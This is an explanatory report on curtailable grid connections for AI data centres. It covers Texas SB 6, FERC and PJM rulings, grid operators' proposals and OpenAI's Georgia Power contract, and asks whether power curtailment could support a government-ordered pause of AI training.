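# Curtailable grid connections for AI data centres: pausing training in power shortages and what it means for oversight

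## Grid shortages, connection queues and AI training

A curtailable grid connection gives a large electricity customer power sooner if it accepts that the utility or grid operator may reduce its supply when electricity is scarce. A grid operator balances supply and demand on a regional power system, as PJM does for the mid-Atlantic United States and ERCOT for most of Texas. Companies building data centres for artificial intelligence have begun to take such connections because their sites need a lot of power quickly. Some of these sites train the most capable AI models. The mechanisms for reducing a data centre's power use in a shortage might therefore also help a government carry out an oversight pause, which is a halt or slowdown of AI training that it orders because of AI risk rather than electricity supply.

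### Why the grid lags behind the buildings

A "large load" is a very big electricity customer at one site, and the threshold varies from rule to rule. Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) list several in *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection*. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, starts at 10 megawatts (MW) for lower-voltage connections and 50 MW for higher-voltage ones, while a Texas law on connecting such customers starts at 75 MW. The biggest AI sites far exceed these thresholds. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks them through satellite images and permits. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment in November 2026. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.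 Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

A company can build a large data centre in 18 to 24 months, but a high-voltage transmission upgrade takes seven to ten years to plan, approve and build, according to the Belfer Center's *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*, a Harvard study of Virginia and Texas. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a wider range of 1 to 3.6 years from breaking ground to reaching a full gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts). The low end is xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site.

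Power plants are also slow to come online. Companies typically ask for power within two years, but US power projects that began commercial operation in 2025 had taken a median of five years from requesting a grid connection, according to Berkeley Lab research reported by Fortune (2026). Equipment adds to the delay, as most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver a large transformer, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor.

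The gap varies widely by location. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a Berkeley Lab review of ways to connect large loads faster, cites the American Transmission Company, which expects 6 to 18 months of study and then 18 to 60 months of construction where it has to extend a line. The total is two to six and a half years, so at the short end there might be almost no gap. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, *Electrical Contractor* puts the average wait for a 100 MW connection at seven years.

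Developers lengthen the queues by filing the same project with several utilities to see which can serve it first. Powell and colleagues point out that this is rational for each developer, since one that applies to a single utility has no alternative if that utility runs late. Some analysts they cite think there are up to ten requests for every data centre that companies will eventually build. ERCOT's queue of roughly 410 GW in April 2026 is therefore a poor forecast of demand, but utilities still have to sort through the requests.

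All these delays stem from the way planners size a grid. Grids store little electricity compared with what they carry, so supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and planners have to provide enough plants and lines for the hours of highest demand, plus a reserve. In a hypothetical region that can supply 100 GW, demand exceeds 99 GW in only 40 of the year's 8,760 hours. The region can already supply a new 1 GW data centre that runs around the clock in the other 8,720 hours. Supplying it in the remaining 40 would require a new power plant, and perhaps a new line, that would be little used for the rest of the year. If the data centre can stay off the grid for those 40 hours, the region can connect it without building either.

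A local line can run short of capacity in hours when the region as a whole has plenty. Each additional site that connects on curtailable terms increases the number of hours in which a site has to cut its power use.

### Firm and curtailable service

Large customers have normally received firm service, meaning that the utility plans to supply the connection's full power at all hours. According to Kahrl and Frick, the utility studies how much generation, transmission and distribution capacity it needs to meet the customer's expected demand in every hour, builds whatever is missing, and charges the cost either to the new customer or to all customers. The new customer may have to wait for the construction.

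Under curtailable (or non-firm) service, the utility or grid operator may reduce the customer's power under stated conditions, which is called curtailment. Power plants have long had two such options when they connect. They can accept "as available" access to the transmission system indefinitely, or accept temporary limits until grid upgrades are finished. Kahrl and Frick note that electricity customers have not had the same options, and that utilities and regulators are now adapting them for these customers. The difference between temporary and indefinite limits is large for an AI developer, because indefinite limits could last as long as the site.

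Curtailable service differs from demand response, a usually paid arrangement in which customers cut their power use when asked. A customer in a demand-response programme normally has firm service, and planners have counted its load in the forecasts they use to decide how much capacity to build. Planners may leave a curtailable customer out of those forecasts. If they do, and the customer then fails to cut its use, the grid has no capacity built to serve it.

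Under these arrangements, data centres get a faster connection in return for agreeing to curtail their power use. OpenAI, for example, has agreed to cut the grid power used by a planned 3.2 GW facility in Georgia by up to 1 GW during grid stress, according to CNA's *Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions*. Most such arrangements have so far been pilots or one-off deals, though in June 2026 federal regulators told grid operators to consider faster connections for flexible sites.

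### What happens in a shortage

Grid operators take a series of steps before they resort to blackouts. The table summarises the steps that PJM (2026) sets out for its region in an emergency manual that took effect on 24 June 2026.

| Stage | What PJM does | Notice or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories and alerts | Warns power companies that capacity looks tight, so that they can put off maintenance | Typically three to five days ahead for an advisory, a day or more for an alert |
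| Market measures | Checks that prices reflect the scarcity and recalls exports | Before any customer has to cut |
| Demand response | Orders enrolled customers to reduce their use | 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice, for at least an hour |
| Maximum generation | Runs plants above their normal economic limit and buys emergency power | Adds supply |
| Backup generators | Has large loads prepare to switch to their own generators | 15 minutes |
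| Voltage reduction | Lowers voltage, usually by 5% | Cut demand by 0.7% in recent tests |
| Firm load shed | Orders utilities to disconnect customers with firm service | Utilities must act within five minutes |

The backup-generator step is aimed most directly at data centres. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM would use it only after exhausting available generation and demand response, and before reducing voltage or shedding load. The last resort is firm load shed, a limited blackout imposed to prevent a wider one. Utilities spare hospitals, police stations and other critical sites, and rotate the outage among other customers where they can.

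PJM's dispatchers will most probably follow this order, but they may change it, skip steps or confine the steps to one area. In an emergency limited to the Baltimore utility's zone, PJM called at 8:45 am for demand response starting at 10:00 am. Together with the utility's own programmes, this provided an estimated 230 MW of relief. By 2:00 pm that was no longer enough, and PJM ordered a 5% voltage reduction, according to the American Public Power Association.

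These steps run alongside a scale of Energy Emergency Alerts from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. At level 1, a grid operator has committed all its available resources and is concerned about maintaining its reserves. At level 2, it turns to demand response, public appeals and similar measures. At level 3, it can no longer meet its minimum reserve requirement, and firm load shed is close or has begun.

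PJM treats "interruptible" or "curtailable" contracts as part of the demand-response steps. A data centre with such a contract can therefore expect to cut its power use well before any household loses power, although the exact trigger depends on its tariff or contract. The notice period matters as much as the order of the steps, because an AI developer with two hours' warning can wind down its computing in an orderly way, while five minutes may leave little time to do anything except switch to batteries and generators.

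### Training runs, inference and batch jobs

A training run is the continuous computation, often weeks or months long, that produces an AI model. It runs on thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and advances in steps. In each step, every group of GPUs processes its own share of the training data and calculates how to change the parameters, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. The groups then combine their results and all apply the same update before the next step begins. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which a normal step takes about 20 seconds.

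Most large training systems are synchronous, meaning that no chip can start the next step until every chip has finished the current one. A slow chip delays all the others, and a failed one halts the run. To curtail power use, an operator can set a power cap, which limits a chip's power draw and slows its computing without stopping it. Capping only a tenth of the chips could slow the whole run to their pace, so it makes more sense to cap all of them slightly. This reduces throughput, the amount of training or inference done per second.

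Because chips fail often, developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the run's full state from which it can resume. *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on reducing the overhead of checkpointing, describes the usual method, in which the system copies the model's parameters and the state of the optimiser (the procedure that updates them) from GPU memory to durable storage. After a stop, the run resumes from the last checkpoint and repeats any work done since. Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling training performance, uses this figure to show how fragile synchronous training is.

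One stopped chip normally stops the whole training run, but there is an exception that may become important. Salpekar and colleagues divided a cluster of about 98,000 GPUs into replicas of several thousand GPUs each. When a GPU failed, only its own replica went offline, and the others kept training. They designed the system to survive hardware faults. A developer could presumably also use such a system to switch off some replicas in a power shortage and continue the run at lower throughput, but the paper does not test this.

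Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, differs from training in that requests are mostly independent. If a company loses one server, it can send the traffic to another, possibly in a different region. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a failed server that only generates output can restart in under a minute because it only has to load the model's weights, whereas a training cluster needs its checkpoints. However, a company can rarely postpone inference until the evening because users are waiting for answers.

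Small batch jobs, such as a short experiment or the processing of a dataset, are the easiest to interrupt. They are self-contained, run from a queue and have no user waiting on them, so an operator can hold some back without disturbing the rest. They are also a bigger part of AI development than the attention to giant training runs suggests. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up less than a quarter of spending on research computing at each of three developers (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai), with the rest going to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. Small jobs account for only part of that remainder, since some experiments are themselves large synchronous runs.

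Training and inference also overlap in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. One set of servers generates the attempts, as in inference, while another updates the model. If the first set shut down, the second would soon run out of data to train on.

### Grid draw, computing and the run

If a grid operator tells a 500 MW data centre to take 200 MW less, the company could start generators or discharge batteries. This on-site power replaces grid power, so the site's *grid draw* falls while every chip keeps running. Something similar has already happened by accident. The Belfer Center recounts that in July 2024 a cluster of data centres in Fairfax County, Virginia, removed about 1.5 GW of demand from the grid within minutes. Powell and colleagues explain incidents of this type in Virginia as data centres switching to their backup systems after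 a brief disturbance in the supply. The grid operator could not have told from the drop in demand alone whether any computing had stopped.

On-site power also creates a risk for the grid. Kahrl and Frick give the example of a 300 MW load with 250 MW of its own generation. The owner might willingly accept curtailment of the remaining 50 MW, but if the generators fail during a shortage, the site may draw up to 300 MW from the grid.

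Alternatively, the company could cut computing. It might cap the power of all its chips, or delay batch jobs and send inference elsewhere. The second method could let a training run in the same building continue at full speed.

The company could instead save a checkpoint and stop the training run. Even this may not reduce the site's power use, because the company can give the idle chips to another job within minutes. An order covering one building might also stall a run that extends well beyond it, since Salpekar and colleagues say a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings.

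During a shortage, a grid operator only needs a site to draw less power from the grid, and how the company does that is mostly up to the company. A government that wanted an oversight pause would need the training run itself to stop, and a way to confirm that it had. Whether curtailable connections could help such a government therefore depends on three questions. Can companies reliably cut a site's grid draw for as long as a shortage lasts? Can a large training run stop and resume at tolerable cost? Could a government use either ability for an oversight pause, given that a company with enough generators can satisfy the grid operator and keep training?

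## What laws and grid tariffs require

In the United States, a state law or a grid operator's tariff (the published rates and terms of its service) can require a data centre to cut its power use. Texas has the most direct law. Elsewhere, most of the rules for large power users are still proposals, and in October 2026 federal regulators rejected PJM's plan to cut power to new data centres before other customers.

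### Compulsory curtailment in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (SB 6) became law in June 2025. It covers the ERCOT grid and creates two ways to make a large site draw less power in a shortage.

One rule covers sites with backup generators. A customer that wants a new or expanded connection above 75 MW must tell its utility what backup generators it has, and the utility passes this on to ERCOT. As a shortage approaches, ERCOT may give these customers "reasonable notice" that an order could follow. Once ERCOT has used all its market services except those that keep the grid's frequency steady, it may direct the utility to require the customer to start its generators or curtail its load.

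A site can satisfy the order by curtailing or by running its backup generators, so a site with enough generators can keep all its chips running. Generators count as backup only if they cannot export power to the grid and can together supply at least half of the site's demand. A 1,000 MW site with 400 MW of generators therefore appears to fall outside this provision. The Act does not excuse anyone from emissions limits, so a company whose air permit does not allow it to run its generators would have to curtail.

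The other provision requires a utility, before it connects a customer at transmission voltage, to have a protocol for curtailing that customer during firm load shed and to install the equipment needed. The utility must also confer with the customer, as far as is feasible, to coordinate the load shed. These requirements apply to sites connected after 31 December 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural-gas facilities.

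Utilities usually shed load by switching off local distribution circuits, which serve homes and small businesses. A data centre connected directly to the high-voltage network is not on those circuits, so it can stay on while the area around it loses power. Utility Dive reports the argument that SB 6 could prevent a repeat of the outages during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, when millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. However, SB 6 only ensures that utilities can disconnect new data centres. It does not require them to disconnect data centres before homes.

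The firm-load-shed provision may cover data centres smaller than 75 MW if they are on high-voltage lines. Utility Dive reports a 75 MW threshold, but the subsection itself has no megawatt threshold and refers to any "transmission-voltage customer".

SB 6 also has a voluntary programme and a separate set of rules for data centres that share a site with an existing power plant. The table compares all four provisions.

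| SB 6 provision | When it applies | Notice | Duration | Payment or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup generation or curtailment | After ERCOT has used nearly all its market services | "Reasonable notice", with no number of hours | No limit in the Act | None in the provision |
| Firm load shed | During firm load shed | No minimum; the utility confers with the customer where feasible | No limit in the Act | None in the provision |
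| Voluntary demand reduction | Ahead of an expected emergency | At least 24 hours | Until the alert ends or the load can safely return | Payment through competitive offers |
| Sites sharing an existing power plant | During events that the state commission names | Case by case | Case by case; review at least every five years if the conditions have no end date | Case by case |

Neither compulsory provision limits how long a data centre can be left without grid power, so an AI developer cannot tell from the Act whether to plan for two hours or two days. The storm that prompted the law lasted for days. The developer also has no guaranteed minimum notice to save a checkpoint and wind down a training run.

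### The voluntary programme and the Texas rules

The voluntary programme is much easier to plan around. ERCOT must buy demand reductions competitively from customers of at least 75 MW and give them at least 24 hours' notice. The Texas Legislature barred customers from the programme if they already cut their use when wholesale prices rise or take part in another reliability service, presumably so that ERCOT does not pay for reductions it would have got anyway.

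The Public Utility Commission of Texas proposed details of the programme in its draft rule 25.521. Customers could offer reductions at up to $5,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and the programme would cost $54 million a year. If all the money went to offers at the maximum price, it would buy 10,800 MWh, equivalent to a 1,000 MW reduction for just under 11 hours. That is small compared with the several gigawatts of data centres that Texas expects, though lower offers would buy more. It is unclear whether the commission has since adopted the rule.

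The commission has turned other parts of SB 6 into rules. In September 2026 it adopted connection standards softer than its March draft, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). It dropped a non-refundable connection fee and gave developers more time to reach the milestones for switching on their sites. The commission could not have dropped the backup-generation duty, because SB 6 requires the standards to include it.

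The commission also approved "ride-through" rules in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). Ride-through is the ability of a site to stay connected during a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency. Texas data centres therefore have to be able to disconnect when the utility orders it, but avoid disconnecting abruptly on their own, as the cluster in Fairfax County did in 2024.

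Texas created an option for curtailable connections through a separate process. On 18 June 2026 the commission approved "Batch Zero", in which ERCOT studies projects of 75 MW or more as a group instead of one at a time. Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026) describes a pathway within it for customers who let ERCOT curtail them when local transmission lines are short of capacity. ERCOT expects to publish the batch's transmission plan, with the full list of upgrades, in autumn 2027.

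### Data centres beside existing power plants

A data centre that takes the output of an existing power plant leaves less power for everyone else. SB 6 therefore requires notice to ERCOT before a new large load makes such an arrangement with a plant that was operating on its own in September 2025. ERCOT has 120 days to study the effects, and the commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or attach conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the arrangement counts as approved.

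One possible condition is that the data centre reduces its load during certain events. According to slides by the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) on implementing SB 6, ERCOT intended to recommend that these sites curtail before other firm loads. This is the clearest case in Texas of placing a data centre before other customers in the order of cuts, but ERCOT can only recommend it, and the commission decides case by case.

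Data-centre companies tried to narrow the procedure while the commission was writing the rule. The Texas Register (2026), the state's official journal, sets out their comments and the commission's answers. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, argued that only the utility that physically connects the site to the transmission system should have a say, and that customers who supply their own electricity and expect none from the grid should not count as "interconnected". The commission took a broader view of who provides "electric service" and made both the transmission utility and the local distribution utility parties to the case.

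EdgeConneX, a data-centre developer, asked for a deadline on legal objections because a late one could hold up a project after years of planning. The adopted rule gives the utilities ten days to object after ERCOT files its study. The commission will decide case by case whether it may approve an arrangement in which the local municipal utility or cooperative does not sell the power.

### The federal-state split

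Texas could make these rules largely by itself because the ERCOT grid lies within the state and mostly outside the authority of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Elsewhere in the country, FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. States have exclusive authority over the terms of retail sales (sales to the final user), as Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Co-Location Arrangements* explains.

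Most data centres are retail customers of a local utility, so PJM deals with the utility, which in turn deals with the data centre. FERC's orders therefore refer to an "eligible customer", usually a utility, that takes transmission service on behalf of a large load. A federal tariff can set the terms on which the utility receives that service, but it is much harder to write one that imposes obligations directly on the data centre.

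The Energy Department tried to move this jurisdictional boundary. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary proposed rules to FERC that would standardise how large loads connect to the transmission system, with faster studies for loads that agree to curtailment. According to Akin Gump's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location*, the department's view was that connecting large loads to the transmission system "falls squarely within" FERC's jurisdiction. In a December 2025 order on data centres that share a site with a power plant in PJM, FERC found that it did not need to decide whether it had that jurisdiction.

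FERC's main response came on 18 June 2026, when it issued six "show cause" orders, one for each regional grid operator under its authority. Each order requires the operator to defend its existing tariff or explain how it would fix it. *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, includes a preliminary finding that PJM's tariff appears unjust and unreasonable because it lacks clear terms for large loads. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site, connected above 69 kilovolts and without a power plant behind the same connection.

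The order calls for a service for "flexible" large loads, meaning those willing and able to limit the power they take from the transmission system under certain conditions. It does not make curtailment compulsory for any data centre. FERC also made the reforms forward-looking and told PJM to allow a reasonable period for implementation, to minimise disruption to existing commercial arrangements. A data centre that already has firm service would keep it.

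FERC also claimed only part of the authority the Energy Department offered it. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development* notes that FERC asserted exclusive authority over how operators study transmission service for large loads, including whether the grid needs upgrades. It declined to decide whether it has jurisdiction over other aspects of connecting them. The six orders do not cover regions without such an operator, including much of the Southeast. According to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, the Energy Department's proposal remains open for those regions.

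### Three services for limited grid use

FERC had already designed curtailable services for data centres that share a site with a power plant. In December 2025, it ordered PJM to offer these customers three new services, and it largely upheld that order on 18 June 2026. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* describes how the services work.

- **Interim non-firm service** suits a customer that eventually wants full firm service. Until PJM finishes the necessary upgrades, the site may take grid power only when it is available, on top of what its own plant produces.
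- **Firm contract demand** gives the site firm service up to an agreed number of megawatts. It may never take more than that, and it pays capacity charges only on the agreed amount.
- **Non-firm contract demand** also has an agreed number of megawatts, but the grid operator may curtail them.

The site in Kahrl and Frick's example has a 300 MW load and 250 MW of its own generation, so under firm contract demand it could contract for 50 MW from the grid. If its generators failed, it could not draw the missing 250 MW from the grid and would have to cut its load at once, unless it had other on-site power. A failure of the site's own plant could then disrupt a large training run as much as a grid shortage could.

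In June FERC also opened the new services to customers with their own generation behind the meter (on their side of the utility's meter), as National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) reports. These customers would otherwise have had to take ordinary network service. The change matters for AI developers that cannot wait for a grid connection and so build their own gas plants.

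### PJM's plans and FERC's rejection

While FERC was working on transmission service, PJM was running short of power plants. PJM's independent market monitor wanted large loads to wait in a queue until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. In January 2026 PJM's board instead chose a package under which, according to RTO Insider, large loads would either bring their own capacity or accept curtailment at PJM's request, and new power plants would get a faster route to connection. The monitor had filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could refuse large loads, but FERC denied it.

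PJM's July 2026 auction for the 2028/29 delivery year fell 6,831 MW short of what the region needed, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. On 27 July, PJM's board announced a four-part package that included a register of large loads, a one-time purchase of new capacity and a curtailment scheme called the Interim Resource Adequacy Service.

Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* describes a PJM scheme for new loads of 50 MW or more that did not bring their own generation or otherwise secure supply, with June 2027 as the cut-off. Existing data centres were exempt. In a shortage, PJM would have called for cuts at the new sites before turning to paid demand response. The affected sites would have received compensation at half of a penalty rate that PJM uses for emergency demand response.

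PJM told Reuters that it lacked the authority to cut power to individual sites itself and would rely on utilities and state governments to carry out the reductions, Tom's Hardware reports. So even if FERC had approved the scheme, a state that disagreed with PJM's order of priority could have obstructed it.

FERC rejected the scheme on 9 October. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'* quotes three reasons FERC gave that concerned state jurisdiction. Several provisions appeared to place obligations directly on large loads, which are mostly retail customers. Others appeared to determine which retail customers would lose power. The compensation appeared to set a retail rate, which only a state may do.

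FERC also found that the scheme appeared to discriminate against large loads. Under PJM's terms, a new 60 MW data centre without its own supply would have lost power before an otherwise identical one that connected earlier. Federal law forbids undue discrimination between customers, and PJM had not persuaded FERC that this difference was justified. The difference may still be defensible, because the newer site arrives when the region is already short of capacity.

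FERC approved the register of large loads, which began on 12 October and gives PJM information about the new sites, but the decision left PJM without the power to cut those sites first. FERC commissioner David Rosner supported the aim of cutting non-critical data centres before ordinary customers, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. He wanted state regulators to set clear rules for this, with cuts only after voluntary demand response had run out. PJM's proposal would have made the cuts before turning to voluntary demand response.

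New power plants will not fill the gap quickly either. National Law Review reports that on 29 September FERC suspended the one-time capacity purchase for five months while it examined how PJM would share out the costs. Plants whose capacity is bought this way would have until the 2032/33 delivery year to start operating. In the meantime, compulsory priority cuts for data centres in PJM's region depend on 13 states and the District of Columbia, each of which could set a different order.

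### What the six grid operators propose

FERC gave the operators 60 days to answer its June orders and allowed them to ask for up to 90 more. PJM, MISO (the Midwest and part of the South), CAISO (California) and NYISO (New York) filed their answers on 16 November 2026, and ISO-NE (New England) filed a few days earlier, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. SPP, the Southwest Power Pool, was due to follow that week.

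The table draws mainly on Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the filings. FERC has accepted SPP's bridge service, and the other options are proposals.

| Operator | Option for large loads | Main terms | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | Interim service, firm contract demand and non-firm contract demand | Customer must be able to cut within five minutes; 120-day suspension after a first failure, end of service after a second | Proposed, with a start date of 16 March 2027 |
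| SPP | Bridge service until firm service is ready | Power when available, for up to seven years | FERC accepted it on 5 June 2026 |
| SPP | Price Adaptive Load Service | Load goes to zero when the local price exceeds $25 per MWh; terms of one to ten years; only where the grid needs no upgrades | Proposed |
| NYISO | Firm, non-firm and zero-withdrawal service | Covers loads of 50 MW or more; price trigger well above SPP's | Proposed |
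| MISO | Reforms spread over several filings | Standard cost agreements and financial security; price trigger well above SPP's | Proposed |
| CAISO | Interim flexible connection | Local utilities stay in charge of connections | Proposed |
| ISO-NE | Firm service for customers that bring new power supply | Exit fee and credit support; price trigger well above SPP's for flexible loads | Proposed |

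PJM's November filing differs in legal form from the scheme that FERC rejected five weeks earlier, although both allow a large load to connect sooner in return for curtailment. The new filing defines transmission services of a kind that FERC had ordered, and an eligible customer chooses one on behalf of the data centre. The rejected scheme would have placed duties on a class of retail customers and curtailed them before others. The new services therefore have a better chance of approval, although FERC has yet to rule on their terms.

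PJM's penalties are severe for a company that depends on the grid. An AI developer might choose to pay a fine if the computing were worth more, but few companies could leave a large cluster without power if they lost the service for 120 days. The five-minute response is also demanding for any site without batteries.

In the same filing, PJM proposes to study new generators and large loads together in one 12-month process. This should be twice as fast as the current process, according to a heading in the filing reported by The Vanguard USA. PJM does not expect the first application window to open until late November 2027.

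### SPP's rules already in force

SPP is further ahead than the others. In January 2026 FERC accepted its rules for large loads, which apply whether or not the customer takes curtailable service. FERC's order to PJM lists SPP's operating requirements. A large site must send SPP live data on its load, and the transmission operator must be able to disconnect it remotely. The site may not raise or lower its load by more than 20 MW per minute unless instructed otherwise.

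At SPP's limit of 20 MW per minute, a 1,000 MW data centre would take 50 minutes to ramp down to zero. Under PJM's five-minute rule, a site that had to shed all 1,000 MW would need to do so ten times as fast. The two rules serve different purposes. SPP's limits routine changes that could unsettle the grid, and an operator can override it in an emergency. A company that trains models in both regions would still need equipment and software that can meet both rules.

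SPP's bridge service, Conditional High Impact Large Load Service, supplies power as available until the customer has enough generation and transmission for firm service. It is limited to seven years to push customers to obtain firm service instead of staying on the cheaper arrangement indefinitely. But the Belfer Center estimated that a high-voltage transmission upgrade takes seven to ten years, so a customer whose bridge service and upgrade began on the same day could reach the limit before the line was ready.

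Under the proposed Price Adaptive Load Service, SPP would dispatch the load to zero whenever the local wholesale price rose above $25 per MWh, whether or not there was an emergency. That threshold is much closer to an everyday price than to a shortage price, and is 1/200 of the maximum offer in the draft Texas programme. A site on this service might therefore lose its grid supply very often. The service could suit batch jobs or a site with its own power plant, but it would poorly suit a long synchronous training run with no other power supply.

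The operators also differ over who pays for upgrades. SPP would cap the amount other customers contribute at $500,000 per megawatt of requested load or $25 million, whichever is lower. The cap would therefore be $25 million for any load of 50 MW or more, so a 1,000 MW data centre would get no more help than a 50 MW one and would pay the rest itself. ISO-NE would require customers to bring new supply if they want firm service. Both rules would make firm service more expensive for the largest sites, and some developers may prefer a curtailable connection for that reason alone.

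### What the industry asked for at federal level

Many commenters on the Energy Department's proposal, including the Data Center Coalition and Microsoft, asked for clear and consistent tariff terms, and FERC called comments of this kind persuasive. Data-centre companies did not oppose federal rules as such. Other commenters complained of long delays in connecting large loads in PJM. Consumer advocates and cooperatives were more worried that households would pay for lines built for data centres that then used less power than forecast or never opened.

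FERC responded to the companies by ordering clearer procedures and flexible services, and to the consumer groups by asking for standard agreements under which large loads pay for their own upgrades. In the earlier case, PJM had argued that its existing tariff was adequate because it already allowed data centres to share a site with a power plant. Akin Gump notes that FERC rejected this argument because the permission was of little use to developers who could not find out the rates and terms.

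### Ireland and Great Britain

Ireland requires new data centres to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the capacity they ask for. The Commission for Regulation of Utilities set this rule in its connection policy for large energy users, published in December 2025, which also requires the generation or storage to take part in the wholesale electricity market. In an earlier direction, of November 2021, the commission told the grid companies to assess data-centre applications partly on whether the site could bring generation or storage to match its demand, and whether it could reduce its consumption on request.

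In Great Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem's 2022 decision on network access and charging required local distribution companies to put a curtailment limit and an end date into new curtailable connections. A company that curtails a customer beyond the agreed limit has to pay. Customers covered by the decision therefore know how much curtailment they are accepting when they sign, whereas SB 6 sets no such amount. The decision covers curtailment caused by constraints on the local distribution network, so it does not help the largest data centres, which connect to the transmission system.

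## What companies have agreed to in contracts

OpenAI and Google have signed curtailment agreements with individual utilities while federal regulators and grid operators work out new tariffs. Most of the promised reductions are at sites that do not exist yet, and very little of the agreements is public.

### OpenAI and Georgia Power

OpenAI plans a $20 billion campus called Project Camellia in Effingham County, near Savannah. Georgia Power will supply it with about 3,200 MW under a 25-year agreement. According to Georgia Power's announcement, the utility may reduce that by up to 1,000 MW "during certain times" to keep the grid stable. The power will arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). OpenAI also says the site will cut its consumption before high demand affects households, and it promises a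 yearly public audit of its commitments by an independent firm.

Georgia Power calls the arrangement demand response, but it also expects to build fewer power plants because of it. So for planning purposes, the 1,000 MW looks more like curtailable service.

The public terms omit the details that matter most to an AI developer. Neither company has disclosed how many hours a year Georgia Power may curtail the site, how often it may do so or how much notice it must give, according to Diario TI's November 2026 report *OpenAI lanza en Estados Unidos un programa para aliviar la red eléctrica*. The public description would fit either 40 or 1,000 hours of curtailment a year. OpenAI could plan around 40 hours fairly easily, but 1,000 would affect how it designs the site and what work it runs there.

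### Approval behind closed doors

In Georgia, the utility must give contracts with customers above 100 MW to the staff of the Georgia Public Service Commission at least 30 days before signing them, and the staff may object, according to The Current (2026), a local news outlet. The elected commissioners do not have to vote on the contracts.

Georgia Power submitted a 100-page unsigned contract on 15 July, The Current reported. The staff were preparing to object. On 13 August, a day before the deadline, the utility agreed to treat the contract as if it had been filed on 27 July, which The Current described as buying time to negotiate. This moved the deadline to 26 August. About an hour before it expired, the two sides filed a joint statement saying the staff did "not object".

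That statement, by Georgia Public Service Commission staff and Georgia Power (2026), is almost entirely about money. If a data centre ends its contract early, Georgia Power will not try to recover the lost revenue from customers below 100 MW. It will also set its rates so that large customers' payments lower a typical household's bill by at least $15 a month from 2029 to 2031, up from an earlier promise of $8.50. Bills could still rise for other reasons. The statement does not mention curtailment, so the 1,000 MW is not among the staff's published reasons for accepting the contract.

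A projection of $950 million in annual savings accompanied the approval. Georgia Power (2026) attributes these savings to the revenue it expects from all its new large customers, and the share that comes from OpenAI's flexibility is unknown.

Georgia Power filed the signed contract, which is for 3,210 MW, as a trade secret "in its entirety", according to Haswell's cover letter in *Executed Large Load Contract Filing* (2026). AJC's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026) reports that the utility had also completely redacted the public versions of the six earlier contracts under the same rules. Georgia Power has now agreed to publish a summary of each new contract and a twice-yearly report on its data-centre customers.

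### What the critics wanted

Three environmental groups had asked the staff to object: NRDC (the Natural Resources Defense Council), the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy. They were mainly concerned that other customers would pay for power plants built for OpenAI. Georgia divides the cost of new plants among classes of customers according to their demand at peak times, and the groups warned that households could pay roughly half the cost under this method.

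They asked for a contract of at least 20 years, a minimum bill based on at least 80% of the contracted power, exit fees, and collateral. The 25-year term meets the first request, but the public cannot check whether most of the others were met.

The groups also wanted the commission to publish the main terms of every large contract, including those on curtailment, and to consider requiring a commission vote on contracts above a threshold such as 500 MW or $1 billion of investment. In NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power*, Eddy Moore of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy objected to a "routine, 'behind closed doors' approval process". Georgia Power usually argues, according to AJC, that publication could put it at an economic disadvantage. That is a reasonable argument for hiding prices, but a much weaker one for hiding how many hours a year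 a utility may curtail a site, because other customers need that number to judge how far the promise protects them.

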